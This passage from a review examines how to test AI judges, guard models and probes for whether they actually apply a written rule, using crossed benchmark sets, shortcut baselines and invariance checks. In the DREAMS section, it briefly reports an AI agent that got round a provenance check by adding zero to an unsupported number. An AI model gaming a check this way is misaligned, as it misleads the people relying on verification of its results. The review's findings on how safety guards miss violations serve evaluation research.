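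| Tosses a fair coin for each cell | 2 of 4 on average | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 |
| Applies the rule | 4 of 4 | always | always | always |

The coin-tosser gets all four right with probability ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, or 6.25%. No other rate of independent guessing does better, because a judge that flags each case with probability p succeeds with probability p²(1 − p)², which is largest at p = ½. A score of zero is more informative than a score of 6%, because someone tossing coins through 200 sets would get all four right in 12 or 13 sets on average, and in none only about once in 400,000 attempts. Several of the detectors that Sadhu and colleagues tested scored zero, which suggests that they respond consistently to something other than the combination of rule and item.

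Joint scoring also distinguishes between judges with the same per-cell accuracy. A judge that is right on 75% of cells, with independent errors, gets all four cells right in about 32% of sets (0.75⁴). An additive judge that always gets three of the four cells right is also 75% accurate, but it never gets a whole set right.

Tests of image captions use the same idea. Each group in *Winoground* (2022) has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. A model gets credit for a group only if it scores both correct pairings above both wrong ones. Chance is 1/6 rather than 1/16, as *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) notes, because only one of the six ways to choose the two highest of the four scores is correct. The group score is also more lenient than a yes-or-no verdict on each pairing, since the threshold between right and wrong pairings can differ from group to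 group, while a judge in use usually has one threshold for everything.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, think the group score is too strict. They count a group as correct if the two right pairings together score higher than the two wrong ones (D > 0), which happens by chance half the time. Under this rule, the Winoground score of SigLIP, an embedding judge, rose from 10% to 67%, and GPT-4.1's rose from 70% to 91%. GPT-4.1's new score is above the estimated human score of 85.5%, but the human score is based on the stricter rule.

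The right measure depends on the question. Suppose the first image scores 0.35 with its own caption and 0.34 with the other, while the second scores 0.26 with its own caption and 0.25 with the other. D is positive, so the scores contain information about the pairing. But the wrong caption on the first image (0.34) outscores the right caption on the second (0.26), so no threshold separates right from wrong. Matching works because the tester knows that each caption belongs to exactly one image, but a judge that scores one post or picture at a time has no such guarantee.

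### Edits that should change nothing, and edits that must

If irrelevant details affect a judge's scores, the judge will sometimes change its verdict on a controlled pair for the wrong reason. Testers therefore also measure invariance. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) audited five judges of image captions for invariance, including CLIPScore and a judge based on GPT-5. Most pictures showed one prominent object, with a caption such as "There is a bed." The researchers flipped, rotated or rearranged the picture, or added an adjective to the caption.

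They also estimated how often such an edit would reverse the order of two nearly tied captioning systems, whose average scores differ by 0.7%.

| Edit | Typical change in score | Order reversed, CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Picture flipped top to bottom | 6–8% | 28% |
| Object moved within the picture | 7–9% | 36% |
| Picture rotated by 10 degrees | 4–6% | 18% |
| Adjective of origin added | −7% for "African", about +1% for "American" or "European" (CLIPScore) | 16% |
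| Adjective of price added | −6.2% for "expensive", +2.0% for "cheap" (CLIPScore) | 12% |

The paper defines the last column as a rate per image, so rankings based on averages over a whole collection may flip less often. The GPT-5 judge showed the same tendencies to a smaller degree.

Two controls make the audit more convincing. Blurring the original image changed the scores much less than moving an object did, which suggests that the score changes were not mainly due to damage to the picture. Three annotators also compared the two versions in each of 480 edited pairs. A majority found both versions acceptable in 97.3% of pairs and had no preference in 96.6%.

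The adjectives are the weakest of the edits, because a photograph of an ordinary bed doesn't show whether it is expensive, and a judge might reasonably give a lower score to a claim the image doesn't confirm. But that lack of confirmation would not explain why the score differs by about eight points between "African" and "American" for the same bed, since the picture supports neither word. The pattern also persisted, though more weakly, in human-written captions.

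How serious a 7% shift is depends on how much a real error changes the score. For a caption with a cosine of 0.30, the shift is about two points on the scale used by Zhou and colleagues, where changing "and" to "or" moved the score by 0.46. The two results come from different images and captions, but if the proportion is typical, an object's position can affect the score more than a logical word does. Agarwal and colleagues roughly halved the unwanted shifts by subtracting an estimate of them from each score. This correction works only for the kinds of edit that someone has thought to test, and it doesn't make a judge's score respond to a rule.

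Invariance tests apply to rules as well. Sadhu and colleagues tested a guard model that takes a list of policies. They reordered the list and added irrelevant policies to measure how often these edits changed the model's verdict, which should have stayed the same.

The opposite risk is that accuracy may stay the same after the rule is deleted because the test is too insensitive to detect any change. One positive control is an edit that must have an effect if the test works. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the scenario and kept the rule, the AUROC of their own detector fell from 0.95 to 0.56. The crossed benchmark needs a different positive control, a judge that can solve it, because otherwise the items might be garbled. One language model failed when limited to a one-word answer but solved most of the sets it was given when it could reason step by step.

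### Negatives that a blind model can spot

A controlled negative fails if something other than the property distinguishes it from its partner. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, found this fault throughout an earlier generation of caption tests. Programs had made the incorrect captions by swapping or replacing words, producing captions such as "The grass is eating the horse" and "Olives and grape inside a plate." The researchers used two models that never see the image, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar, and chose the caption each model rated higher. On nine of ten tasks, at least one of these text-only models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP.

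The fault also exaggerated the benefit of a proposed remedy, NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on altered captions. On program-made negatives of the kind it had trained on, NegCLIP scored 94.5%, while CLIP given ordinary further training on the same images scored 77.1%. On better-written negatives, the scores were 88.3% and 84.8%, so most of the apparent gain probably came from skill at spotting odd captions.

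ChatGPT wrote the better negatives, under instructions to keep the captions sensible and fluent. People then removed those that were still true of the image, since changing "child" to "girl", for example, may leave a caption correct. Hsieh and colleagues measured how much more plausible and grammatical each right caption was than its wrong partner, and they dropped pairs until the differences were symmetric around zero, which brought both blind models down to about 50%. They left out negation because the word "not" would have marked the wrong caption. A crossed design can include it, since "no dog" is true of one picture and false of the other.

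The filtering removed text-only shortcuts only for the two models used to do it. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a caption model, showed it no images at test time, and had it choose the more likely caption. It reached 82.4% on SugarCrepe, while CLIP, with the images, reached 72.9%. Even two models related to the grammar model used in the filtering scored 68%. One shortcut was length. Some wrong captions add an object or attribute, and a language model's total probability for a text falls as words are added, so choosing the more probable caption mostly meant choosing the shorter one. This got more than 90% of those pairs right.

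Models like these are shortcut baselines, deliberately limited so that they can succeed only if the test has a flaw. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), which audits questions about traffic videos, turns the comparison into two figures:

Blind Gap = accuracy without the video − accuracy of guessing  
Visual Gain = accuracy with the video − accuracy without it

A large Blind Gap means that the questions leak their answers, so a judge may have used the leak to get its score, but the gap doesn't prove that it did. A small gap doesn't prove that a test is free of leaks, because a different baseline might exploit one that the first baseline didn't. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) therefore combines several interventions on video tests. Removing the video shows whether the questions can be answered without it, removing the question shows whether the answer options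 alone suggest the right choice, and shuffling the options shows whether their position affects the choice.

Baselines should also be trained on part of the test, so that they can pick up any patterns that give away the answers. *NaturalBench* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers from half of each of several popular image tests, without the images. On the other half, GPT-3.5 did far better than chance and sometimes matched a model trained with the images. *NaturalBench*'s own test pairs each of two images with each of two questions, and each question has a different answer for each image. After the same training on this test, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. Crossing images and questions in this way balances the answers by design, which filtering can only approximate. In the benchmark of Sadhu and colleagues, every rule and every scenario appears equally often with each verdict,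 and classifiers based on word counts scored an AUROC of exactly 0.500 when given the rule, the scenario or both.

### A protocol

Crossing does not guarantee that the intended answers are correct, so people still have to check the items. For NaturalBench, annotators discarded about 800 of 2,000 candidate image pairs because a caption fitted both images. Sadhu and colleagues had 45 of their 200 sets inspected and found four with cosmetic slips and none with a real flaw. Finding no real flaws in 45 sets is still compatible with real flaws in about one set in twenty.

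1. State the rule as a condition, and let a program work out the correct verdicts. Where no program can, use people who haven't seen the judge's output.
2. Write sets of two rules and two items, in which each rule and each item is correct once as a violation and once as compliant. Keep the wording, length and format the same within a set, and choose at random which rule comes first.
3. Show the items to at least two people who don't know the intended answers. Ask them what differs between the two items and what the verdict is under each rule, with "cannot tell" as an option. Discard the set if they disagree, or if they notice a difference that the edit was not meant to make.
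4. Train shortcut baselines on some of the sets and test them on others, using the rule alone, the item alone, and word counts from both. If one of them beats chance, rewrite the sets instead of deleting the pairs that this baseline happened to solve.
5. Add rewordings that should leave the verdict alone, and one change that must affect it, such as removing the item. Run a stronger judge or a person on the same sets to confirm that they are solvable.
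6. Fix the judge's threshold on separate data. Then report how often it gets all four cells right, next to the 6.25% expected from guessing, together with the two pair scores, which show whether it neglects the rule or the item.

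## Experiments on judges that are given a written rule

A text judge that reads the rule along with the case has all the information it needs to apply the rule. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether detectors of rule violations use the rule. They examined their own activation probe, several guard models, and a language model prompted to act as a judge.

### Deleting the rule

The probe uses a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally) at the end of each case. It averages them over a few examples that violate the rule and, separately, over a few that comply. It then scores a new case by its position along the line between the two averages.

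The main test used OmniCompliance, a collection of cases from 20 fields, including data protection, financial regulation and the content policies of Reddit and GitHub. Each case has a rule, a scenario and an outcome, such as a fine. The researchers removed the outcome because it reveals the answer, then refitted the probe under five conditions.

| Text the probe received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario with the correct rule | 0.952 |
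| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with rules shuffled within the field | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from another field | 0.955 |
| Correct rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

Removing or replacing the rule caused no significant drop in any of the 20 fields. On four larger models the average change was also below 0.004, although two of them had small but significant drops in two fields each. The researchers refitted the probe each time, so these results show that the rule adds nothing to its accuracy. A probe fitted with the rule might still respond to it, but another test makes this unlikely. The probe fitted on OmniCompliance was tested, without refitting, on pairs that join the same scenario to a permissive rule and a prohibitive one, and its AUROC was 0.502, about chance.

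The probe seems to respond largely to tone. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a similar probe to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and it scored 0.914 on OmniCompliance without any examples of violations. When they added one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a case, the original probe reversed its verdict on 72.4% of the violations it had caught. Before the experiments, they had set a target of beating the best of several simple baselines in at least 12 of the 20 fields, but the probe did so in only 11.

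The probe may still be useful for sorting cases by risk, but its AUROC of 0.952 is no evidence that it checks a case against a rule.

### Guards with and without access to the rule

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard classify content by a fixed list of harms and never receive the rule, so they cannot respond when it changes. Sadhu and colleagues treat this as a limit on the guards' intended use. This limit is not evidence about guards that read a policy.

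Latent Policy Guard (LPG), a model with four billion parameters, accepts custom policies. The researchers gave it 200 violating cases, each with a list containing the violated rule and four irrelevant ones. LPG flagged 182 of them. The researchers then edited the lists without changing the cases.

| Edit to the list of policies | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove the violated rule | 44.5% |
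| Replace it with its permissive counterpart | 7.1% |
| Reorder the list | 7.5% |
| Add more irrelevant policies | 2.7% |

Reversing the decisive rule changed the verdict about as often as reordering the list of rules, which should not affect the verdict. Yet LPG usually identified the right rule, citing its position correctly in 91 to 95% of cases where the violated rule was in the list.

With the permissive rule in place, all 200 cases are compliant, but LPG still flagged at least 169 of them. That is a false-positive rate of at least 84% on matched negatives, compared with a true-positive rate of 91%. Removing the rule had about six times the effect of reversing it, although the case breaks no rule on the list either way. One explanation is that LPG is more likely to flag a case when the list includes any rule on the same subject, whatever that rule allows.

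LPG's developers had found a weakness of this kind in two other guards that read policies. When they removed the violated policy, one guard changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases and the other in 36%.

Supplying the policy can reduce accuracy. On DynaBench, a test of whether conversations break a stated policy, LPG had an AUROC of 0.913 with no policy, 0.681 with the correct one and 0.687 with a policy from an unrelated case. The likely cause is that LPG reads at most 1,024 tokens, so a policy pushes part of the conversation out of its input.

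### Results on the crossed benchmark

OmniCompliance cannot show whether a detector can use a rule, because most of its scenarios reveal the answer without one. In the crossed benchmark, which has 800 cases in 200 sets, the scenario alone does not reveal the answer. Guessing solves 6.25% of the sets.

| Detector | AUROC | All four cells right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
| Activation probe fitted on OmniCompliance | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
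| Best probe trained on crossed sets | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| LPG, with the rule as its policy | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one-token verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

The last two rows come from the same language model with the same rules and items. Sadhu and colleagues ran the reasoning version on only 40 sets, with one prompt and one random seed. The reported percentage matches 29 sets out of 39, so one set seems to have dropped out of the count. The 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 85%, and even the lower end is far above guessing. The researchers caution that they did not give the two versions equal computation. A model that writes a hundred tokens makes about a hundred times as many passes through its network, and that alone might help. They therefore claim only that the benchmark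 is solvable, not that step-by-step reasoning is necessary or sufficient.

The reasoning judge's remaining errors were apparently concentrated in a minority of sets, perhaps because some rules were harder to parse. The judge got both verdicts right in 79.5% of the pairs that join one item to two rules. If its errors on these pairs had been independent, it would have solved at most 63% of the sets (0.795²).

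The one-token judge had looked much better on the pairs that keep the scenario and reverse the rule. It distinguished the two versions 86.5% of the time, which suggests that it had picked up on how strict the rule sounded. Three commercial models did worse on those pairs when given the same prompts without an example. GPT-4o scored 46%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 26% and Claude Haiku 4.5 23%. Although a shortcut in the test can explain a high score, it can't explain these low ones, because a judge that applied the rule would also have passed. The prompts were designed for the smaller model, which may explain part of the gap. Sadhu and colleagues think these results depend too much on the judge to support a conclusion about rule blindness.

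### Benchmarks that word counts nearly solve

Sadhu and colleagues used classifiers that only count words to check seven public tests of compliance. Good results on such tests might seem to contradict the findings above.

| Benchmark | Best word-count AUROC | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | Verdicts narrated in the text |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | Human experts |
| SafePyramid | above 0.90 | Which rule applies |
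| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | Enforcement records |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | Narrated verdicts and metadata |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | Moderation labels |
| IFEval | 0.574 | A program that checks the text |

They conclude that the first four cannot show whether a detector uses the rule, that CompliBench is borderline, and that only FlexBench and IFEval are usable. They explain that the writer usually knows the outcome before writing the case, either from having decided to write a violation or because the case is one whose outcome is already known, and the vocabulary reflects that outcome. Expert labels do not fix this. In AIReg-Bench, the experts may have judged every document correctly, but the compliant and non-compliant documents differ in style.

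SafePyramid is flawed in a different way because a judge can do well by recognising the rule without reading the conversation. Some rules are evidently broken much more often than others. A judge that uses only word counts from the rule scores above 0.90, while one that uses only word counts from the conversation scores exactly 0.500. On a subset where the rule text is identical and the labels are opposite, the rule-only score falls to 0.500.

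The shortcut in DynaBench is also narrower than the classifier's score of 0.982 suggests. The classifier reached that score when it was trained and tested on different parts of the test set, but it did little better than chance on the test set when it was trained on the benchmark's official training data. A detector trained on other data may therefore not have learned the telltale words.

### Many rules at once

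Real policies contain dozens of rules, and a judge may read all of them in one prompt. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the verdicts. The study used 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and 500 conversations between users and AI models. Six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, assessed every conversation against each rule separately and against all 57 together.

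When judges saw the full list of rules instead of a single rule, the verdict rate changed significantly for 37 to 45 of the 57 rules (65 to 79%), depending on the judge. Nearly all of these changes were towards leniency. In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw the full list. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as being concise or warm, but every judge also became more lenient about a safety rule that forbids a model from pursuing goals beyond its assigned ones.

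If breaking any rule breaks the ruleset, the two procedures should agree. Liao and colleagues code a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0, and require that

verdict on the full ruleset = highest verdict on any single rule

The judges broke this equation in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations when given two rules, and in 40 to 80% when given all 57. When they had to list a verdict on each rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list, so faulty addition was not the cause. But the listed verdicts differed from those the judges gave when they assessed the rules one at a time.

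The study has no correct answers to compare with, so the lenient verdicts may sometimes be the better ones. False alarms also add up across separate calls. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of single-rule calls, and these errors are independent, then checking 57 rules separately will produce at least one false report on 68% of fully compliant conversations (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). These false alarms could explain part of the rise in inconsistency with more rules. The inconsistency still matters to anyone using such a judge, because the number of rules in the prompt changes how strict a policy they get.

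In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) asked judges to decide whether a response satisfies each of several constraints, for example that it contains exactly two sentences or avoids the letter "e". Human annotators provided reference answers for 653 constraints, labelling 555 as satisfied, 33 as partly satisfied and 65 as violated. A judge that always answered "satisfied" would be 85.0% accurate. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%, and only three of the eleven configurations tested beat that baseline.

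Macro-F1 is a fairer measure here. For each label, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with how many of the items that deserve the label receive it. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Always giving the most common label would score about 0.31, while the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 0.637, so the judges do detect some violations. They were weakest on partly satisfied constraints, which they labelled satisfied more often than partly satisfied. With so few examples of the two rarer labels, small differences between judges mean little.

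Policies also contain rules that change the effect of other rules. For example, a platform may prohibit depictions of violence but allow them when someone shares them to condemn it. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke the public policies of several platforms into 93 elementary rules and 92 relations between them, and built 2,166 cases, each with an image and a text. The relations are of four kinds: a rule overrides another, a rule applies only if another condition holds, a rule shifts the threshold at which another applies, or rules are relevant together but do not affect each other.

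| Task, macro-F1 unless stated | Best of ten models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which rules a case activates | 0.693 | 0.912 |
| Identify how the rules are related | 0.648 | 0.867 |
| Decide whether the evidence is sufficient for a verdict | 0.645 | 0.889 |
| Give the verdict once the missing context is supplied | 0.671 | 0.915 |
| Get every version of a case right as the context changes | 35.4% of cases | 84.2% of cases |

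The relation task uses only the policy text, so difficulty with images cannot explain the errors. But a model might apply a relation correctly without being able to name it. For example, it might allow a news photograph under an exception but be unable to label the exception as an override. The task in the last row is closer to what a moderator needs. It keeps the image and text the same while changing the stated audience or purpose, and a model gets credit only if it is right every time. Models that gave plausible verdicts one at a time often failed to change them when the context required it.

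### Evidence that models do follow rules

The most direct contrary evidence comes from experimental work on legal judgment. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used short stories in which someone may have broken a rule, and varied separately whether the conduct violated the rule's wording and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. For a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent disturbance, the cases include:

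| | Disturbs customers | Disturbs nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Brings a dog | A noisy pet dog | A well-behaved service dog |
| Brings no dog | A squawking parrot | Lunch with a friend |

The models responded to the rule's wording as well as its purpose, whereas a judge that responded only to bad behaviour would treat the parrot like the noisy dog and the service dog like the friend. In the first experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 rated on a seven-point scale whether the person had broken the rule. In newly written stories, breaking the rule's wording raised the rating by about 2.6 to 3.5 points and defeating its purpose raised it by about 2.4 to 3.2. Breaking the wording raised the ratings of 115 human participants by 2.8 points.

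The researchers wrote the new stories after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories than in the published ones, and all four models shifted in the same direction. A second experiment with newer, cheaper models varied the instructions and reversed the scale. The models' average ratings still correlated with the human ones (median correlation 0.91).

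This is good evidence that language models can respond to the content of a rule, usually while answering with a single number. It conflicts less with the crossed results than it seems to, because each story keeps the same rule and changes the conduct. The new stories also reuse familiar prohibitions, with "No Dogs Permitted" becoming "Dogs are forbidden". A model that had learned what such bans usually mean could answer correctly without relying much on the written rule. Testing for this would require an unfamiliar rule, such as one that allows dogs in a restaurant but bans parrots.

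The tasks also differ in difficulty. Recognising that a service dog is a dog takes one step, while the crossed sets take several, each of which depends on the one before.

Judges can also be part of a system that divides the work into small questions. *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that run simulations of materials, where an unsuitable setting can produce a plausible but invalid number. Ordinary code first confirms that every value comes from a recorded source. One agent had got round an earlier version of this check by adding zero to an unsupported number, which gave the number a valid record. After the code check, a language model judges each setting using the stated purpose of the calculation and the agent's reason for the choice, and a second judge checks whether the settings are compatible.

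Wang and colleagues refined the judges' rules by trying to defeat them, and report that the resulting rules transfer across five judge models. This suggests that the wording is robust to a change of model, but it does not show that the rules transfer to new cases. Rules that people have revised in response to particular defects should catch those defects with any competent judge, so a test of how well the rules generalise needs defects that played no part in the revision. The full system also used about 13 times as many input tokens as the version without these checks.

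### What separates success from failure

The negatives in the test affect scores the most. The same probe scores 0.95 when violations sound like violations and about 0.50 when they do not. Among judges evaluated on the same test, the effect of explicit reasoning varies widely.

| Study | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sadhu and colleagues, crossed sets | Reasoning instead of a one-token verdict | AUROC up from 0.507 to 0.849 |
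| Lee and colleagues | Reasoning mode switched on | Macro-F1 up by 0.02 to 0.05 in all four models compared |
| Lu and colleagues, sufficiency of evidence | Prompt to reason first | Macro-F1 changed by −0.04 to +0.02 |
| Nunes and colleagues | More reasoning effort | No detectable change for most models |
| Liao and colleagues | Compulsory verdict on every rule | Less inconsistency in three judges, more in two |

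These results may mean that reasoning helps most when a verdict depends on intermediate results, such as which of two limits applies, because a one-token answer leaves no room to write them down. A longer answer may not help when the standard is ambiguous or when the judge has to notice that information is missing. This is a conjecture, since no single study varied the number of steps while keeping everything else the same. Reasoning can also make verdicts less stable. Over five repeated runs on *MCJudgeBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its label on 2.9% of constraints without reasoning and on 14.1% with it.

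Stronger models do better on some tasks. In *RuleSafe-VL*, the three commercial models scored between 0.555 and 0.648 at identifying relations between rules, while the general open models scored between 0.198 and 0.371. But Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, was the best at deciding whether the evidence was sufficient. Probes trained on the crossed sets also did better on larger models, scoring at chance on a one-billion-parameter model and 0.616 and 0.670 on two eight-billion-parameter models. Sadhu and colleagues did not run a frontier model on those sets, so their results do not show whether a much stronger judge could solve them in one token. The verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the newest judges in these studies, still changed when other rules surrounded the relevant one.

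Training a model for one skill can leave it weak at others. LLaVAGuard, a model trained for moderation, was better than a general model of the same size at identifying which rules a case activates (0.559 against 0.470), but much worse at identifying how rules are related (0.047 against 0.256). The two models may also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of moderation training.

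The wording of the task affects a judge's score, and this effect is easy to mistake for a defect in the judge. When Sadhu and colleagues asked a language model one fixed question, whether a request was harmful, it scored 0.179 on AIReg-Bench, far below chance. They count this as another case of rule blindness, but the question did not mention a rule. Adding more of the rules to the prompt does not reliably help. When Lu and colleagues added the elementary rules and their relations, macro-F1 on the sufficiency task changed by between −0.04 and +0.06.

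Revising the rules looks more promising. Liao and colleagues reduced the inconsistency between single-rule and full-ruleset verdicts by rewriting the ruleset automatically while leaving the judge unchanged. Training the judge to agree with its single-rule verdicts also reduced the inconsistency. Neither result establishes that the verdicts became more accurate, since a judge that never finds a violation would also be perfectly consistent.

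## Experiments on judges of images and video

A vision-language judge has to extract the facts of a case from pixels, whereas a text judge receives them in words. Its verdict can therefore be wrong because it misread the scene or because it misapplied the rule to a scene it read correctly. Better perception would fix only the misreadings, and accuracy alone does not show which kind of error the judge made. One way to find out is to give the judge the facts in writing and see whether its verdicts improve.

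### Success and failure in a grid world

Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs of runs for GridWM-Judge, a benchmark of grid-world games in which a player picks up keys, opens doors and walks to a goal. Each pair begins with a successful run. To make the matched negative, they changed the starting state, for example by moving the goal, and replayed the same moves. They used the simulator to confirm that the player now failed. Both runs have the same moves and drawing style, so a judge can't use those features to tell which run succeeded.

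In the main test, the judge sees an example of a successful run, then a run to assess, each as a series of still frames. It must work out the goal from the example and decide whether the second run achieves it. A pair of assessed runs, one successful and one failed, counts as solved only if the judge assesses both correctly. Tossing a coin would solve 25% of pairs, and always giving the same verdict would solve none.

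On 432 pairs, GPT-5.4 solved 32.2% (95% confidence interval 27.8 to 36.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.8% (6.2 to 11.6%). Claude scored so far below random guessing that it must have given the same verdict to both items in most pairs. A run on 12 pairs suggests that this verdict was usually "fail", since Claude rejected 11 of the 12 failures but accepted only 3 of the 12 successes. GPT-5.4 accepted 9 successes and rejected 6 failures.

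Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro another 98 pairs in three forms: the frames alone, selected observable facts about the run as text, and both together. The text left out the goal, the reward and the outcome.

| Evidence | GPT-5.4: pairs solved | GPT-5.4: goal identified | Gemini 3.1 Pro: pairs solved | Gemini 3.1 Pro: goal identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 46.9% | 40.5% | 60.2% | 39.5% |
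| Text | 76.5% | 90.5% | 92.9% | 91.2% |
| Frames and text | 76.5% | 87.4% | 99.0% | 92.9% |

When the judges received text instead of frames, the share of unsolved pairs fell from 53.1% to 23.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 39.8% to 7.1% for Gemini. More than half of GPT-5.4's failures and about four fifths of Gemini's therefore depended on reading the run from images. Errors in reading the images cannot explain the remaining failures, because the judges had the facts as text.

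This division is approximate. The judges also identified the goal more than twice as often with text, so part of the gain may come from knowing what counted as success. The researchers chose which facts to list, while a judge that sees only frames has to pick out the relevant ones. GPT-5.4's improvement is less certain than it appears in the table, because the nine kinds of game differ. The confidence interval excludes zero when the researchers resample pairs, but includes it when they resample kinds of game.

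In a separate test of 18 groups, GPT-5.4 accepted only 6% of the successful runs, even though the prompt named the goal. GPT-4o accepted 28% when it received the frames as one large image and 78% when it received them as separate images, but the prompts and other conditions also differed between these versions.

Models sometimes appear unable to see what is in an image because of faults in the testing software. At first, only 9% of Gemini 3 Flash's descriptions of single scenes passed a strict threshold, but the scoring program had been unable to read most of its answers. After the researchers fixed how the system generated and passed on the output, 45% passed.

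### Small errors in good answers

Most judges of images assess answers or pictures that another model produced, and these usually contain errors subtler than a missed goal. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, made more than 4,000 edited items to test whether judges notice such errors. They started with good answers to questions about images and good pictures generated from prompts, then introduced one of 40 kinds of error into each. For example, a book under a table might move on top of it, or a car might appear in a picture whose prompt said "no cars". People checked the results, discarded errors that were too obvious, and set aside harmless edits, such as paraphrases.

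The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. When a judge scored items one at a time, the researchers counted an error as missed if the edited item got the same score as the original. When the judge saw both versions side by side, a miss meant failing to choose the original alone. When the judge scored the edited item against the original as a reference, a miss meant giving the edited item full marks.

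| Method of scoring | Errors missed in answers | Errors missed in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One item at a time | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| One item at a time, with a mark for each listed quality | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| Side by side | 13–23% | 32–36% |
| Side by side, with a verdict on each listed quality | 12–16% | 18–26% |
| Compared with a reference | 15–22% | 22–30% |

Each range spans the four judges' results. In the pictures, violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to detect, and visible inconsistencies of style or composition were the easiest.

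A judge that scored at random on a five-point scale would give two different scores 80% of the time, so by the measure for single items it would "miss" only 20% of the errors. The measure therefore needs a baseline, which the harmless edits provide. When Gemini scored answers one at a time without further guidance, it changed its score after 67.7% of harmful edits and 56.6% of harmless ones. In the terms Chen and colleagues use for text judges, its sensitivity was 0.68 and its invariance only 0.43. Another judge, given a list of qualities and a marking guide, changed its score after 73.6% of harmful edits and 74.2% of harmless ones.

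These counts do not record whether a score rose or fell. A judge could lower its score after harmful edits and raise it after harmless ones, and the counts would not show this useful difference. Still, the miss rates alone cannot show that a judge responded to the error.

Khan and colleagues recommend side-by-side comparison because it missed the fewest errors. Gemini chose the original over the harmful version of an answer in 86.9% of cases. But when the edits were harmless, its verdict was unaffected in only 14.6% of cases. The researchers suggest that judges tend to prefer one of two items even when they should call a tie. Side-by-side comparison also requires a second version of the item, which a platform screening a single photograph does not have.

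Gemini models produced both the originals and the edits, which may have helped Gemini as a judge. Its lead over the other three judges is therefore weaker evidence than the errors that all four missed.

### Photographs that almost satisfy a rule

Only some of these edits break an explicit rule. In *COCOLogic-V2*, Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026) used ten rules about the objects in ordinary photographs, such as "exactly two of the categories bottle, cup and pizza". They listed every combination of objects that satisfies a rule and changed one element of each to get near-boundary negatives. For the example rule, these negatives are photographs with only one of the three categories or with all three. Photographs with none of them are far from the boundary, and a judge can reject them without understanding the rule.

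The learned judges in the main experiment were classifiers trained on 25,000 labelled photographs. They learned each rule from the labels alone, without a statement of the rule. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on photographs that satisfy the rule and the accuracy on those that do not. Guessing gives 50% on this measure and on the near-boundary negatives alone.

| What the classifier used | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on near-boundary negatives |
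|---|---|---|
| Concepts detected by CLIP, small neural network | 86.5% | 27.1% |
| Photograph, ResNet-50 (an image classifier) | 86.8% | 40.5% |
| Detected objects, small neural network | 92.1% | 48.5% |
| True object labels, weighted sum | 94.0% | 44.1% |
| True object labels, small neural network | 99.6% | 94.3% |

The CLIP-based classifier accepted nearly three quarters of the photographs that broke a rule by one element. Its balanced accuracy was still 86.5% because most negatives are far from the boundary.

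The last three rows separate perception from rule-following more clearly than the grid-world test does. With the same kind of network, replacing detected objects with true labels raised balanced accuracy by 7.5 points and near-boundary accuracy by 45.8 points. One missed cup can reverse the verdict on a photograph near the boundary, whereas a few detection errors matter little for a photograph far from it.

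The weighted sum failed even with perfect labels because it is additive, like the judges that cannot solve a crossed set. Suppose a bottle, a cup and a pizza add b, c and p to the score. The average score is (b + c + p)/3 for photographs with one category, 2(b + c + p)/3 for those with two, and b + c + p for those with all three. These averages are evenly spaced, so the middle one cannot be higher than the other two. Therefore, no weights and threshold can accept every pair while rejecting single categories and the full set. The small neural network is not additive, and it learned nearly all of the rules.

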